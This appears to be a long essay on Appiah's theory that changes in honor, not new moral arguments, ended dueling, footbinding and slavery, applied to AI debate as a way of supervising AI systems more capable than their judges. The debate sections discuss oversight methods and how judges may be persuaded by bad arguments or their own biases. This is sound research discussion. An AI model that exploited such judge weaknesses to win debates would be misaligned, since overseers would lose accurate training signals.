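# Argument, Honor and Social Change in Moral Revolutions, and What They Imply for Supervising AI by Debate

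## What moral revolutions are and why they matter to AI supervision

A moral revolution is a large change in moral conduct and sentiment within a short period, typically a generation or two. The end of slavery in the British Empire is a standard example. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah made such changes the subject of his book *The Honor Code* (2010). He took the idea from Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions, and reasoned that if those upheavals had taught philosophers something about knowledge, moral upheavals might teach them something about moral life. Moral revolutions are slower than political ones and usually take a generation, he said in Big Think's *Can Individuals Spark a Moral Revolution?*

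Other philosophers use the term a little differently. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, found that nearly all of them define it as a change in a community rather than in a single person, and that several require both attitudes and behavior to change. Philosophers disagree about how fast the change must be. Appiah speaks of "a large change in a small time", while Robert Baker, who has written on revolutions in medical ethics, allows many generations between the first dissenters and a change in how people live. A moral revolution also doesn't have to be an improvement, since Baker's examples include the medical ethics of the Nazis.

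In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had publicly accused him of dishonesty. Dueling was illegal, and the church forbade it. It was also "obviously crazy", Appiah said in The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Honor and Moral Revolutions* (2010), because the better or luckier shot wins, whether or not he is right. Everybody knew this, but many people still thought Wellington had to fight. Around 1850 two members of Parliament fought a duel, and the London *Times* mocked them mercilessly. This order of events puzzled Appiah because, on his reading, nobody had found a new objection to dueling in between.

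His other two cases are footbinding and slavery. Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet for nearly a thousand years, despite moral criticism and failed bans. Most places then gave up the custom within a generation around 1900. Britain, a leading slave-trading power in the eighteenth century, outlawed the trade in 1807, and in 1833 Parliament voted to free some 800,000 enslaved people in the colonies.

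Appiah concluded that new moral arguments had not ended any of these practices. He wrote, in a passage that the philosopher Troy Jollimore quotes in BN Review's *The Honor Code*, that the arguments against them "were well known" long before they stopped, and that people were not "bowled over by new moral arguments" when they did. The change was in honor, which Appiah defined in an interview with Big Think as an entitlement to respect under some code. Dueling began to make a gentleman look ridiculous, footbinding began to disgrace China in the eyes of its own educated elite, and British workers began to feel slavery as an insult to everyone who labored. This explanation surprised Appiah. In a bookshop talk, WGBH Forum Network's *Kwame Anthony Appiah*, he recalled reading repeatedly that the Chinese literati dropped footbinding because it stained the national honor, and thinking that there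 were better reasons not to hurt little girls.

Morality still has a part in this account. Appiah holds that shaming people works only if they agree, at some level, that they have done wrong, so the old arguments against slavery may have helped shaming work. The historian David Brion Davis, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, doubts that these arguments had long been widely known. Many Britons, French and Americans first met the case against slavery only in the late eighteenth century, he writes, and the first antislavery societies date from the same years.

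### Four jobs for an argument

"Argument did not end dueling" can mean several things. An argument can show that a practice is wrong, convince individuals that it is wrong, change what people do, and explain why a change came when it did. Whether it succeeds at one of these tells us very little about whether it succeeds at the others.

Suppose a doctor tells a father that smoking in the car harms his children, and he agrees at once. He keeps doing it for six years, then stops in the month when other parents at the school gate start making remarks about it. The doctor's argument was sound and convinced him, but it cannot explain on its own why he stopped that month. The argument still mattered, because if he had believed the smoke was harmless, he might have dismissed the remarks as fussiness and kept smoking.

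An argument can also move people without being sound. In 1898 the Chinese reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that Europeans and Americans were strong because their mothers did not bind their feet. The biology was dubious, but Davis thinks Kang's arguments about national competition and honor were new and central to the campaign that followed.

Scholars disagree most about the fourth job. Klenk and colleagues report that the philosophers they survey agree on one point, that moral revolutions never happen by "cogent, rational arguments" alone. The word "alone" makes this a weak claim. It is compatible with Appiah's view that honor drives moral revolutions, with Baker's view that committed dissenters start them, sometimes by reasoning, and with a third view that gives most of the weight to economic and political conditions.

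Arguments can also change a society indirectly. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, call moral reasoning a direct cause of progress if enough people reason their way to a better belief to change society. It is an indirect cause if it persuades only a few people, and prestige, law or the wish to conform then spreads the belief to everyone else. A pamphlet that convinced two hundred well-placed readers could therefore greatly affect when a reform happened, even if the wider public never considered its reasoning. Rehren and Blunden examine the claim that reasoning directly causes progress and conclude that nobody yet knows whether it is true, because the evidence is missing. They do not claim that reasoning has no effect.

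### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers of AI systems face a related question when they decide what to reward. In much of AI training, the system produces an answer, something grades it, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Grading is easiest when there is a ground truth, meaning an independently known right answer to check the grade against. An arithmetic problem has an answer key, and a computer can run new software to see whether it passes its tests.

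Many tasks have no such key. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. People can label a photograph themselves, so a system can learn by copying them. They may be unable to make a robot do a backflip, but they can see whether it did one. For harder tasks, people can neither produce a good result nor reliably recognize one. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out an entire social science research project. The project involves many small choices, each with several plausible options, and even an expert would struggle to vouch for the finished paper.

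Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) states the problem as a question: "how can we correctly reward desired behaviours for superhuman systems?"

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, is one such method. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who won. One side's win is the other's loss, and the verdict is the training signal, so over many rounds both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. After training, users can skip the exchange and take the opening answer.

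Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration for and against both places, but does not need to, because each debater has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case. The dispute narrows to something the judge can assess. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go masters is stronger by letting them play and counting the score at the end.

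Supervision by debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can establish whether it holds in a given setting. Researchers have mostly tested it on questions where they know the answer and the judge does not, so that they can measure the judge's accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known facts about science and technology and found that human judges went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct after a debate, while weaker AI judges mostly made no comparable gain.

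### Why moral questions are harder

Moral questions have no agreed answer key for an experimenter to withhold. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They could count how often each side won but not how often the judge was right, since neither the judge nor the debaters had access to a correct answer.

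The other difficulty is that the judge's own moral views may be wrong. A debate about a trip to Bali can be settled by a fact, such as how long a passport takes, but a debate about dueling may depend on whether a gentleman's good name is worth a life. A judge in 1800 would probably have answered that from the code he grew up with. Irving and colleagues raised this problem themselves, asking, "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They also point to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by what one already believes rather than by its logic. The mathematical guarantees that theorists have proved for debate help little here, because they take human judgments as the standard, as Li and colleagues do. If the judge's basic moral sentiments are wrong, a debate that works as designed could leave them unchanged and supply better arguments for them.

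Appiah's histories sharpen this difficulty. Debate rewards debaters for winning arguments, but if moral progress did not come from winning arguments, that reward may not teach moral judgment.

How far this worry applies to debate depends on whether moral arguments failed to convince people or failed to change what they did. Training by debate needs the judge's verdict, but the judge doesn't have to live by it. A gentleman in 1829 could have ruled against dueling and fought a duel the next day, and his ruling would still have been a good training signal. According to Appiah, many duelists knew that dueling was wrong. The dangerous cases for debate are those where sound moral arguments failed to convince the people who heard them, or where bad arguments convinced them just as well.

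Some experimental evidence already supports the worry. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a small language model for arguing moral dilemmas well, and it became more decisive without becoming a better moral judge. However, the model graded its own arguments, so the result is only indirect evidence about debate before a separate judge.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

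Nobody can rerun the nineteenth century without the pamphlets to test their effect. According to Rehren and Blunden, an investigator who wants to call one thing the cause of another must instead show that the two occur together, that the supposed cause comes first, and that no third factor produces both.

Case histories are most useful for establishing the order of events. A dated sermon, ban or petition shows what some people had heard and when, which bears directly on why a practice ended when it did. Village and census records let an investigator compare districts and ask what differed between them, since a custom may disappear from one decades before the next. These records reveal much less about why any particular person changed their mind. Suppose the share of Britons who had read antislavery tracts and the share who opposed slavery both rose over the same twenty years. The readers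 and the new opponents might still have been largely different people, in which case the rise in opposition did not come mainly from tracts convincing their readers. Public moral speech can also come late, from speakers joining a cause that is already winning for other reasons.

Opinion surveys get closer to belief, because pollsters can ask a population the same question over many years. They also allow a direct test of the view that arguments drive change. *Global directions of change in moral norms* describes *moral argument theory*, according to which norms shift because people keep exposing one another to arguments for and against them, while the arguments themselves stay the same. This is nearly the opposite of Appiah's inference, since it means that unchanged arguments can keep changing opinion. If the balance of arguments on an issue predicts which way opinion moves, that supports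 the theory, but rising wealth or longer schooling could still be the real cause. People can also change their answers to a pollster without changing their conduct.

Experiments on people deal with the third factor by giving an argument to a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups. But the changes they measure are much smaller than a moral revolution. In one experiment that defenders of moral reasoning cite, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman shifted people's ratings of a moral dilemma by about half a point on a seven-point scale by changing which of two dilemmas they read first. Abolition required people to go from accepting slavery to rejecting it. Small shifts might add up to a change that large, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that followed the same people long enough to find out.

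Researchers can repeat experiments on AI systems far more often. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges and 507 from people. Such experiments also test debate directly rather than through a historical analogy. On moral questions, they can measure which side persuades the judge, whether rewording alters the verdict, and whether the judge favors whoever speaks last, but not whether the winner was right. Irving and colleagues suggested partly getting around this by choosing a subject on which people answering alone are prone to bias, then testing whether the bias shrinks when the debate runs for two or three steps instead of one.

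## Appiah's theory of honor and his argument from timing

Appiah took his core idea about honor, that it is a right to respect, from the anthropologist Frank Henderson Stewart. In an essay on honor in civic life, Appiah argues that every society assigns such rights, though societies differ in what earns or forfeits them and in how people show respect.

The rules that assign these rights make up an honor code. They depend on a person's identity, so a code can require an act of one person and forbid it to another. In eighteenth-century England, a gentleman had to answer a challenge from another gentleman. If a man of lower rank challenged him, the proper response was to horsewhip the challenger. A gentleman who broke the code lost his right to respect, and if he cared about his honor, he felt ashamed.

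The respect that counts usually comes from people who acknowledge the same code, a group Appiah calls an honor world. Contempt from outside that group often has little effect. In Chapter 16's *Rehabilitating Honor*, Appiah said that many Americans don't care what Pakistanis think because they don't respect Pakistanis, while many Pakistanis ignore American contempt because they sense no respect behind it.

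### Peer honor, competitive honor and the honor of groups

Appiah divides honor into two kinds, using a distinction the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect means judging someone favorably by a standard, as tennis fans do with Rafael Nadal. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to treat them. In *The Life of Honor*, Appiah (2012) gives the example of a driver who is careful around a police officer. The driver recognizes the officer's power but need not think the officer is good at his job.

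Competitive honor goes with appraisal respect and comes in degrees. Peer honor goes with recognition respect, and all members of a group in good standing have it equally. The Duke of Wellington, who had beaten Napoleon, had far more competitive honor than the Earl of Winchilsea. But they had equal peer honor, so Wellington felt he had to challenge Winchilsea to a duel.

The distinction also helps Appiah answer people who think honor belongs to aristocracies. He holds that human dignity is a right to recognition respect that everyone has, and that it is compatible with admiring some people more than others. He told Julian Baggini in The Philosophers' Magazine's *In Defence of Honour* that he respects Meryl Streep's acting, but that this doesn't entitle her to get into a restaurant ahead of him.

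The philosopher Jeremy Fischer (2011), in his review *Honor Code*, thinks Appiah blurs the two kinds. In Appiah's book, peer honor includes thinking well of the person, because people can lose it by behaving badly. Fischer replies that English gentlemen wanted deference from peasants and did not care whether the peasants thought well of them. Winchilsea's offense was to treat Wellington as no gentleman should treat another, whatever he privately thought of him. Appiah also wrote of human dignity that "if you fail to live up to your humanity, you can lose it", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that even terrible people keep their human rights. His lecture of January 2012 is closer to Fischer's view, describing dignity as something nobody earns and saying that recognizing it does not require rating a person highly.

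People can also gain or lose honor through what others in their group do. Appiah recalled on The Kojo Nnamdi Show that when he left for university, his father told him not to disgrace the family name. He applies the same idea to nations, defining patriotism as an investment in the honor of one's country, so a patriot feels shame at its misdeeds even without having taken part in them. When a listener wrote in that she felt no patriotism, he agreed that appeals to American honor would not influence her.

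Appiah thinks this kind of honor can move people further than a sense of right and wrong does. His example is Captain Ian Fishback, an American officer who reported his own side's abuse of prisoners. Morality may keep a soldier from abusing prisoners himself, Appiah writes, but "it takes a sense of honor to feel implicated by the acts of others." Troy Jollimore, who quotes the line in BN Review, doubts how far this motive reaches. The University of Virginia is proud of its student honor code, yet in a 2001 survey more than 95 percent of its students who knew of cheating or other violations had not reported them. The figure may mean that honor is a weak motive on a modern campus, or that the students were loyal to a different code, under which nobody informs on a friend.

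### Deserving respect and merely getting it

Appiah uses Bernie Madoff to show that honor differs from reputation. Madoff gave stolen money to charities, sat on their boards and enjoyed a great deal of respect that he was not entitled to. A person with a sense of honor cares first about being entitled to respect. Appiah told The Philosophers' Magazine that such a person would "blow the whistle on herself" if people admired her for something she hadn't done.

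Someone with a sense of honor therefore has three reasons to be honest. Lying is wrong, and a liar does not deserve respect. Both reasons apply even if nobody finds out. She also enjoys others' respect and would suffer if she lost it, but this reason applies only if she might get caught. When an honor code and morality agree, honor adds to the motives for doing right.

The political theorist Sharon Krause (2011), in *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, accepts this definition but says that Appiah's histories do not fit it. In his appeal to the Chinese throne, Kang Youwei dwelt on how foreigners ridiculed footbinding. Krause finds almost nothing in Appiah's account about a code that Kang was trying to live up to, and concludes that the cases show that caring about reputation is morally useful.

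Appiah gives his best answer in the 2012 lecture, where he says Kang minded Western contempt because he shared the standard behind it and agreed that binding girls' feet was pointlessly cruel. Kang's appeal offers some support, since he complains in it that the custom "harms the love of parents for their children". But the appeal begins and ends with ridicule, and a petition is weak evidence of its writer's motives anyway, because petitioners pick the reasons most likely to persuade the reader.

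This disagreement affects how much credit moral arguments deserve. If Kang was ashamed because he thought footbinding cruel, the old arguments about cruelty helped move him. If he only wanted foreigners to stop laughing, he would have had the same reason to attack a harmless custom they found funny.

### Why Appiah keeps honor apart from morality

Appiah uses "morality" narrowly, for what people owe to one another, and "ethics" more widely, for living well. Respect is part of a good life and honor concerns respect, so in the book honor is an ethical value but not a moral one. He points out that universities give honorary degrees to great scholars without checking whether they are good people, and that thieves have a code of honor. Speaking with Baggini, he went further and called honor a normative system separate from both morality and ethics.

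The separation allows Appiah to describe a man who believes both that a duel is wrong and that he must fight it. Appiah doubts that there is always a higher standpoint from which to settle such a conflict. In *The Law of Honor*, Appiah (2017) still treated honor as a threat to law, morality and reason that people can nevertheless put to good use.

The philosopher Dan Demetriou (2013), reviewing the book in *Mind*, argues that honor counts as moral by Appiah's own definition. Appiah takes morality to cover what people owe one another, and if someone has a right to respect, other people owe it to her. Honor also has the features philosophers usually look for in a moral value. It regulates how people treat each other, and those who accept it let it override other concerns. Duelists risked death, exile and God's anger for it. Demetriou claims only that honor is a candidate for a moral value,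 and he allows that it could be a false one whose demands are incorrect.

Appiah could reply that not every debt is a moral debt. A chess player owes her opponent a move within the time limit, but she does nothing immoral by letting the clock run out. He could add that many people who lived under honor codes also distinguished honor from morality, since they called dueling wrong and fought anyway. This reply answers the point about owing better than the point about overriding, because people don't risk exile to follow a rule of chess, as they did to follow an honor code.

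Whether honor counts as part of morality changes what Appiah's histories show. If it does, Kang's complaint that footbinding shamed China was a moral argument, and moral argument played a large part in ending the practice. On Appiah's narrower definition of morality, his conclusion is only that arguments about what people owe one another were not enough.

### The argument from timing

Appiah's causal argument has the same form in each of his historical cases. Laid out in steps, it runs:

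1. People knew the arguments against the practice long before it ended.
2. The practice continued anyway.
3. The honor code then changed, so that the practice began to cost people respect.
4. Within about a generation, the practice ended.

Appiah infers from the first two steps that new moral arguments did not end the practice, and from all four that the change in honor did. He has stated the first conclusion with varying confidence. In the 2012 lecture he said that what ended footbinding "cannot have been the discovery of arguments against it". He told Baggini only that new arguments did not lead to the change "to a significant degree".

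The negative conclusion follows if the premises are true, at least as a claim about new arguments. A condition that was the same in 1700 and 1900 cannot by itself explain why a custom was still practiced in 1700 but not in 1900. It can still be a necessary part of the cause. If someone drops a lit match in a barn on Tuesday and the barn burns down, oxygen doesn't explain why the fire came on Tuesday, because it was there all year, but the match would have gone out without it.

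People usually call the match the cause of a fire because it is what changed. Philosophers still debate how causes differ from "mere background conditions", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, and the answer often seems to depend on what was normal beforehand. In a factory that welds metal in an airless chamber, sparks are routine, so an investigator would blame a fire on the leak that let air in. So when Appiah puts moral arguments in the background of his histories, we can infer that the arguments were old, but not how much they contributed.

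A good test of whether the old arguments were necessary would be a case in which people came under the same pressure to feel ashamed but did not think they were doing wrong. Appiah's own examples suggest that the pressure then fails. He said on The Kojo Nnamdi Show that the Chinese would not have been concerned if Westerners had despised them for a reason they rejected. He told Chapter 16 that he is not ashamed that Americans permit abortion, because he does not think standard abortions are wrong. He also recalls that when Presbyterian missionaries in Kenya campaigned against female genital cutting in the 1930s, they revived a practice that had been dying out. Only the Kenyan case has a historical outcome, and its cause is unclear. The missionaries' critics may have rejected the moral claim, or they may have felt insulted by the people making it.

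If shame works only on people who know that a practice is wrong, a listener asked Appiah on the same program, isn't it crucial how they come to think so? Appiah agreed that "you have to begin with the recognition of the wrongness". His theory does not explain where that recognition comes from, and moral argument is an obvious candidate.

### How wrongness can explain shame

Appiah writes that honor and morality are "separate systems", yet he also writes that the wrongness of footbinding and slavery was essential to the arguments that they were shameful. Fischer finds this puzzling because, if the systems are separate, it is unclear why an act's wrongness should make it dishonorable.

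Honor and morality can be separate and still connected. A golf club's rules are not part of the criminal law, but the club can have a rule that expels any member who commits fraud. The crime then explains the expulsion, though fraud would still be a crime if the club dropped the rule. Appiah makes a similar point in the lecture, where he says that honor needs a standard for judging people, "and sometimes the standard is moral." This removes the contradiction and explains how the old moral arguments contributed, since they helped persuade people that the standard applied to what they were doing.

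The answer works better for some cases than for others. Appiah's sentence about wrongness and shame mentions honor killing, footbinding and slavery, but not dueling. Fischer notes that aristocrats had a nonmoral reason to find dueling shameful, since lower-class men had taken it up. In Appiah's account, British workers who opposed slavery were also defending their own honor rather than the dignity of the slave. In those two cases the shame could have arisen without the moral arguments, so the evidence that those arguments were necessary is weaker.

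Fischer also doubts that honor and morality feel separate to the people who live by them. He says it is hard to believe that an act is both wrong and honorable without facing some dilemma. Appiah can accept this, because we should expect such dilemmas if his theory is right. He describes one in his example of a father who weeps after killing his daughter for honor.

### What people knew, and what else changed

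The first premise is ambiguous, because people can know an argument without accepting it. Appiah often means that they accepted it. He reads Thomas Jefferson's long, rambling sentences on slavery as the work of a man who knew deep down that it was wrong. For footbinding he cites a proverb, "One pair of tiny feet, but two wells full of tears," which shows that people knew how much binding hurt. A mother could know that and still think binding was right if her daughter would otherwise struggle to find a husband, and as the judge of a debate she would sincerely have ruled for it.

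Old arguments might also help explain when a practice ended. If they won over a few more people each decade, the practice could collapse once enough people were persuaded, even though the arguments had not changed. David Brion Davis suggests in The New York Review of Books that the traditional arguments against dueling "acquired new pragmatic force" as social classes and public opinion changed. Ruling out such effects would require estimates of how many people accepted the arguments at different dates, which case histories rarely provide.

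Appiah's positive conclusion, that honor made the difference, is harder to establish because other things changed at about the same time. Businessmen and officials were displacing the British aristocracy, and China had lost a series of wars to foreign powers. Those defeats made Chinese scholars care what foreigners thought, which made footbinding embarrassing. The wars therefore explain the timing of the change better than honor does. Appiah can fairly answer that honor is still a cause if it is one link in a causal chain, and that military defeat alone does not explain why reformers turned against footbinding in particular.

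People may also laugh at a custom when it is already dying. The duel that the *Times* mocked in 1852 was perhaps the last in England. The article came too late to explain why duels had become rare, so if ridicule does explain it, that ridicule must have come earlier.

### Is honor special?

Demetriou doubts that honor is uniquely important to moral revolutions. He argues that when people come to see that a practice is harmful or unjust, institutions that rest on other values, such as honor or religion, will tend to resist the change. Someone could write a similar book claiming that moral revolutions must wait for religious feeling to change, with chapters on free speech, gay marriage and the separation of church and state.

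Appiah has a good reply on dueling. Church, law and reason all opposed it, so honor was what kept it going. But his cases can show only that honor sometimes matters a lot, not how often, because of the way he chose them. He became interested in footbinding because he had read that national honor ended it. He then chose dueling, as he explained in the talk recorded by WGBH Forum Network, because honor was so clearly involved. Appiah conceded to Baggini that "maybe I am slightly overstating the case", and said he was writing against a default view that gave honor no role.

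Demetriou's other objection is that honor has principles of its own. Appiah treats an honor code as whatever a group happens to respect. Demetriou thinks "honor" also names a system of rules about when people deserve status. For instance, opponents should be equals and fight fairly, and prestige should depend on performance instead of race or sex. He cites a Pakistani human rights advocate, quoted in Appiah's book, who asked, "What sort of honor is it to open fire on an unarmed woman?" On his reading, she was arguing that the killers had misunderstood honor, not appealing to a separate morality.

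Appiah could answer that these principles are not universal, since real codes have often tied status to birth and sex. But a reformer only needs to find a conflict within the local code, not appeal to universal principles. Either way, people can argue about what honor requires, and argument may partly cause a change in an honor code.

### Honor killing as a test

Appiah applies his theory to honor killing, a practice that has not ended. In an honor killing, relatives kill a woman, usually because they believe she has had sex outside marriage. Some victims had been raped. A United Nations report in 2000 estimated that families murdered perhaps 5,000 women and girls a year in this way, and in 2010 Appiah put the number in Pakistan at about 1,000. Honor killing also occurs outside Muslim countries. Until 1981, Italian law set a sentence of only three to seven years for a man who killed his wife,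 daughter or sister in anger on discovering an illicit affair.

These honor killings show clearly that honor can sustain terrible wrongs, and Appiah does not deny it. He argues that the first two steps of his historical pattern have already happened in Pakistan. Forty Pakistani clerics have condemned the killings as contrary to Islam, and he believes that the killers themselves sense that they are doing wrong. He therefore thinks that repeating the moral case will not be enough, and that campaigners should try to change the honor code.

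Appiah points to the lawyers Asma Jahangir and Hina Jilani, who told Pakistanis that killing a woman of one's own family brings shame. Their argument draws on a tension within the honor code, which makes men responsible for protecting the same women it requires them to kill. Another argument appeals to collective honor, on the grounds that a state founded for Muslims disgraces itself by tolerating a practice that Islam forbids.

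Appiah saw early signs of success, including young men with posters that said "honour is protecting my sister". Jollimore objected that nobody had yet shown that such appeals work, and a few posters are not enough to show it. In 2010 Appiah hoped that honor killing could end in about twenty years if campaigners went about it properly. Honor killing is a better test of his theory than his historical cases, because he stated his expectation before knowing the outcome. But a fall in killings would support the theory only if the honor code changed first and stricter law enforcement could not explain the fall.

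## The end of dueling in Britain

Dueling should suit Appiah's theory better than his other cases, because men fought duels for honor. It is also unusually well documented. The duel that opens his book left behind letters, memoranda and a long eyewitness report by Wellington's doctor.

In early 1829 Wellington's government moved to let Roman Catholics sit in Parliament. The Earl of Winchilsea, a fervent Protestant on the right wing of Wellington's party, attacked him in a letter to the *Standard* newspaper. Wellington had recently helped found King's College London as an Anglican institution, and Winchilsea wrote that this had been a trick to hide "his insidious designs" against Protestant liberties. As Dolphin explains in *Gentlemanly Satisfaction* (1996), Winchilsea and his allies had made similar charges in Parliament, where immunity protected them. Outside Parliament, a politician could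 safely attack an opponent's opinions and even his intelligence, but if he attacked a gentleman's character, he risked being challenged to a duel.

Under the rules, each man chose a second, a friend who tried to settle the quarrel with an apology and arranged the duel if that failed. Wellington chose Sir Henry Hardinge, his secretary at war, and Winchilsea chose the Earl of Falmouth. They exchanged notes for two days. Winchilsea would express regret only if Wellington declared that he had not been planning the Catholic measure when he backed the college. Wellington refused to answer the charge as a condition of an apology, and on the evening of March 20 he demanded "satisfaction."

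They met the next morning in Battersea Fields, south of the Thames. Falmouth wanted the men to stand eighteen paces apart, but Hardinge insisted on twelve. At the word "fire," Wellington raised his pistol, hesitated when he saw that Winchilsea's arm was still at his side, then shot and missed. People who knew him disagreed about whether he had meant to miss. Winchilsea fired into the air. Falmouth then produced a written statement of regret. Hardinge threatened to resume the duel unless the statement contained the word "apology," so Falmouth penciled it in.

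Winchilsea had planned to do this. The night before, he had written to Falmouth that he had been wrong to publish the letter and would not shoot at the duke. He added that if he had apologized before facing Wellington's pistol, people might have said things that would make his life "utterly worthless." The duel allowed him to apologize without looking afraid, though it could not settle whether his accusation was true. Shoemaker (2002), in *The taming of the duel*, found that throughout the eighteenth century, men in London came to duel less to defeat an opponent than to show courage.

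Wellington had a political motive as well. A month later he told the Duke of Buckingham that the duel was "as much part of the Roman Catholic question" as anything else he had done to pass the bill. When he read Winchilsea's letter, he had "immediately perceived the advantage" it gave him. He sent his written challenge after the seconds had fixed the time and place, and Dolphin thinks he wanted it on record for publication. The government's newspaper received seventeen of the documents and printed them the same day.

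Appiah says Wellington fought the duel to defend his honor as a gentleman. Wellington's letter to Buckingham suggests that he was also using honor to win a vote. But the plan depended on other peers taking honor seriously, and Wellington believed it had worked because "men were ashamed" to keep repeating the slanders.

George IV approved of the duel. According to Dolphin, about as many people outside Winchilsea's faction praised the duke for issuing the challenge as blamed him for risking his life. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham addressed him as "ill-advised man" and asked him to imagine the confusion if he had died, or had stood trial for murder. The diarist Charles Greville wrote, in an entry reprinted in Prospect's *A satirical view of Wellington's duel*, that everybody had expected Wellington to treat Winchilsea with "silent contempt." So by 1829, even gentlemen no longer found it obvious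 that the code required the prime minister to fight.

### Two centuries of objections

The case against dueling was old by then:

- In the early 1600s James I tried to suppress duels, which monarchs saw as a threat to royal law.
- In 1707 the judges in Mawgridge's case held that when two men arrange a fight and one dies, the survivor is guilty of murder.
- In 1720 John Cockburn published a history of duels that called them "heinous." He also thought it "base" for a trained swordsman to challenge a man who wore a sword only for fashion.
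- In 1728 a pamphlet blamed dueling on "cowardice and atheism," so its author was already using the language of honor against duelists.
- In 1803 Mr Justice Grose said that every lawyer found it "perfectly clear" that killing a man in a duel was murder.

Critics also made the rational objection that the man in the right might lose, as the historian Penelope Corfield notes in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling*.

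These dates support Appiah's first premise, that people knew the arguments long before the practice ended. His second premise, that the practice continued anyway, needs qualifying, because duels became much less deadly. More than a fifth of the men in Shoemaker's sample of London sword duels died. After gentlemen switched to pistols in the later eighteenth century, the risk of death fell to about a third of that. Pistols needed less training, which made the contest fairer, and Shoemaker thinks men also chose them partly to reduce bloodshed. Even before the switch, William Hope, deputy governor of Edinburgh Castle, had promoted a defensive style of fencing so that a duelist could protect himself "as a man of honour" and spare his opponent "as a good Christian." Moral objections to bloodshed may therefore have changed how men dueled long before dueling ended.

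The legal argument had much less effect in court. *The Times* reported that Baron Hotham explained the law to a jury in 1794, then added that a verdict straining it might still be "lovely in the sight of God and man." The *Edinburgh Review* wrote in 1814 that it knew of no case in which the law had been carried out against a man who had dueled fairly. Major Campbell was hanged in 1808 for killing Captain Boyd, but they had fought behind closed doors without seconds. Lorenzo Sabine, a nineteenth-century historian of dueling, concluded that Campbell's real offense was killing Boyd "contrary to established rules."

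These trials bear on whether the arguments against dueling failed to convince people or only failed to change their conduct. Wellington called himself "no advocate of duelling," and Falmouth, close to tears on the field, said that he disapproved of the letter that had caused the fight, but both took part anyway. A juror, much like the judge of an AI debate, had no reputation to defend and only had to give a verdict, yet jurors regularly sided with the honor code. They may have thought dueling was right, or they may only have been unwilling to hang a man for a fair fight, since a murder conviction carried the death penalty.

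### From wicked to vulgar

Appiah explains the end of dueling by changes in who belonged to the honor world of gentlemen and who could observe it from outside. A duel marked both men as gentlemen, since a gentleman did not duel with his inferiors. In the early nineteenth century, newly rich merchants, lawyers and doctors began to duel too, so dueling no longer set the old elite apart. In a line quoted in The New York Review of Books, Appiah writes that "the increasing vulgarity of the duel" finally made its wickedness plain. He borrows the idea from Oscar Wilde. Goldblatt (2010) recounts in *The Honour Code* that Wilde said people would give up war once they found it vulgar instead of wicked.

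Cheap newspapers and wider literacy let ordinary people read about gentlemen's quarrels, and the Reform Act of 1832 weakened the aristocracy's hold on Parliament. Gentlemen now had an audience that did not share their code and could laugh at them. Appiah concludes that ridicule "did more than morality to kill dueling."

Some Victorians agreed with him. Masterson, in *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (2017), quotes a nineteenth-century claim that the aristocracy had abandoned the duel to "ridicule and shopboys." In 1988, the historian Antony Simpson developed a similar explanation, known as the "dandelion" hypothesis, in which the elite dropped dueling in alarm after the middle class took it up. But Banks says in *The Reformation of Space, Place and Mind* (2023) that this hypothesis must "be discarded."

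Banks's earlier article *Killing with Courtesy* (2008) helps explain why. He searched newspapers for middle-class duelists and found few. Lawyers fought five duels between 1790 and 1794, but he could confirm only seven in the forty years after 1800. An index to the main newspaper in Hull, a busy trading port, lists no duels between 1794 and 1825.

Appiah could reply that the elite only had to believe that men of lower rank were dueling. Newspapers encouraged that belief. In 1786 *The Times* reported that two tailors had met in Hyde Park to fight over a woman, and in 1791 it printed the same story again. Tailors became the stock comic duelists of the period. But Appiah argues that moral objections cannot explain the end of dueling because they were so old, and the same reasoning applies to the jokes. By the 1840s people had been laughing at vulgar duelists for more than fifty years. He would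 need to show that the jokes changed, perhaps from mocking tailors who imitated gentlemen to mocking the gentlemen themselves. The cartoons of Wellington are some evidence that they did.

### How many duels were there?

Reliable figures would make it easier to choose between these explanations, but nobody kept a systematic record of duels. Newspapers were most likely to report duels in which someone famous took part or someone was hurt. The historian Donna Andrew notes that many reports were very short and left out the duelists' names, which at least one editor thought it improper to print. Obscure merchants could therefore have fought more duels than Banks found.

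Morton's popular article *Incredible things you never knew about duelling* reports about 1,000 recorded pistol duels between 1785 and 1845, one in five of them fatal, but gives no source. If one man died in each fatal duel, about one in ten participants died, compared with the roughly one in fifteen implied by Shoemaker's London sample. Both rates are probably too high, because harmless duels often went unreported.

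Homicide records give a better idea of when dueling ended. *Killing with Courtesy* cites figures for Kent in which shootings made up 16 percent of homicides in the 1820s, 17 percent in the 1830s and only 2 percent in the 1840s. The figures cover a single county and include shootings that had nothing to do with honor, but they suggest that deadly duels stopped rather suddenly, about a decade after the Reform Act.

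### Middle-class critics and the test of a gentleman

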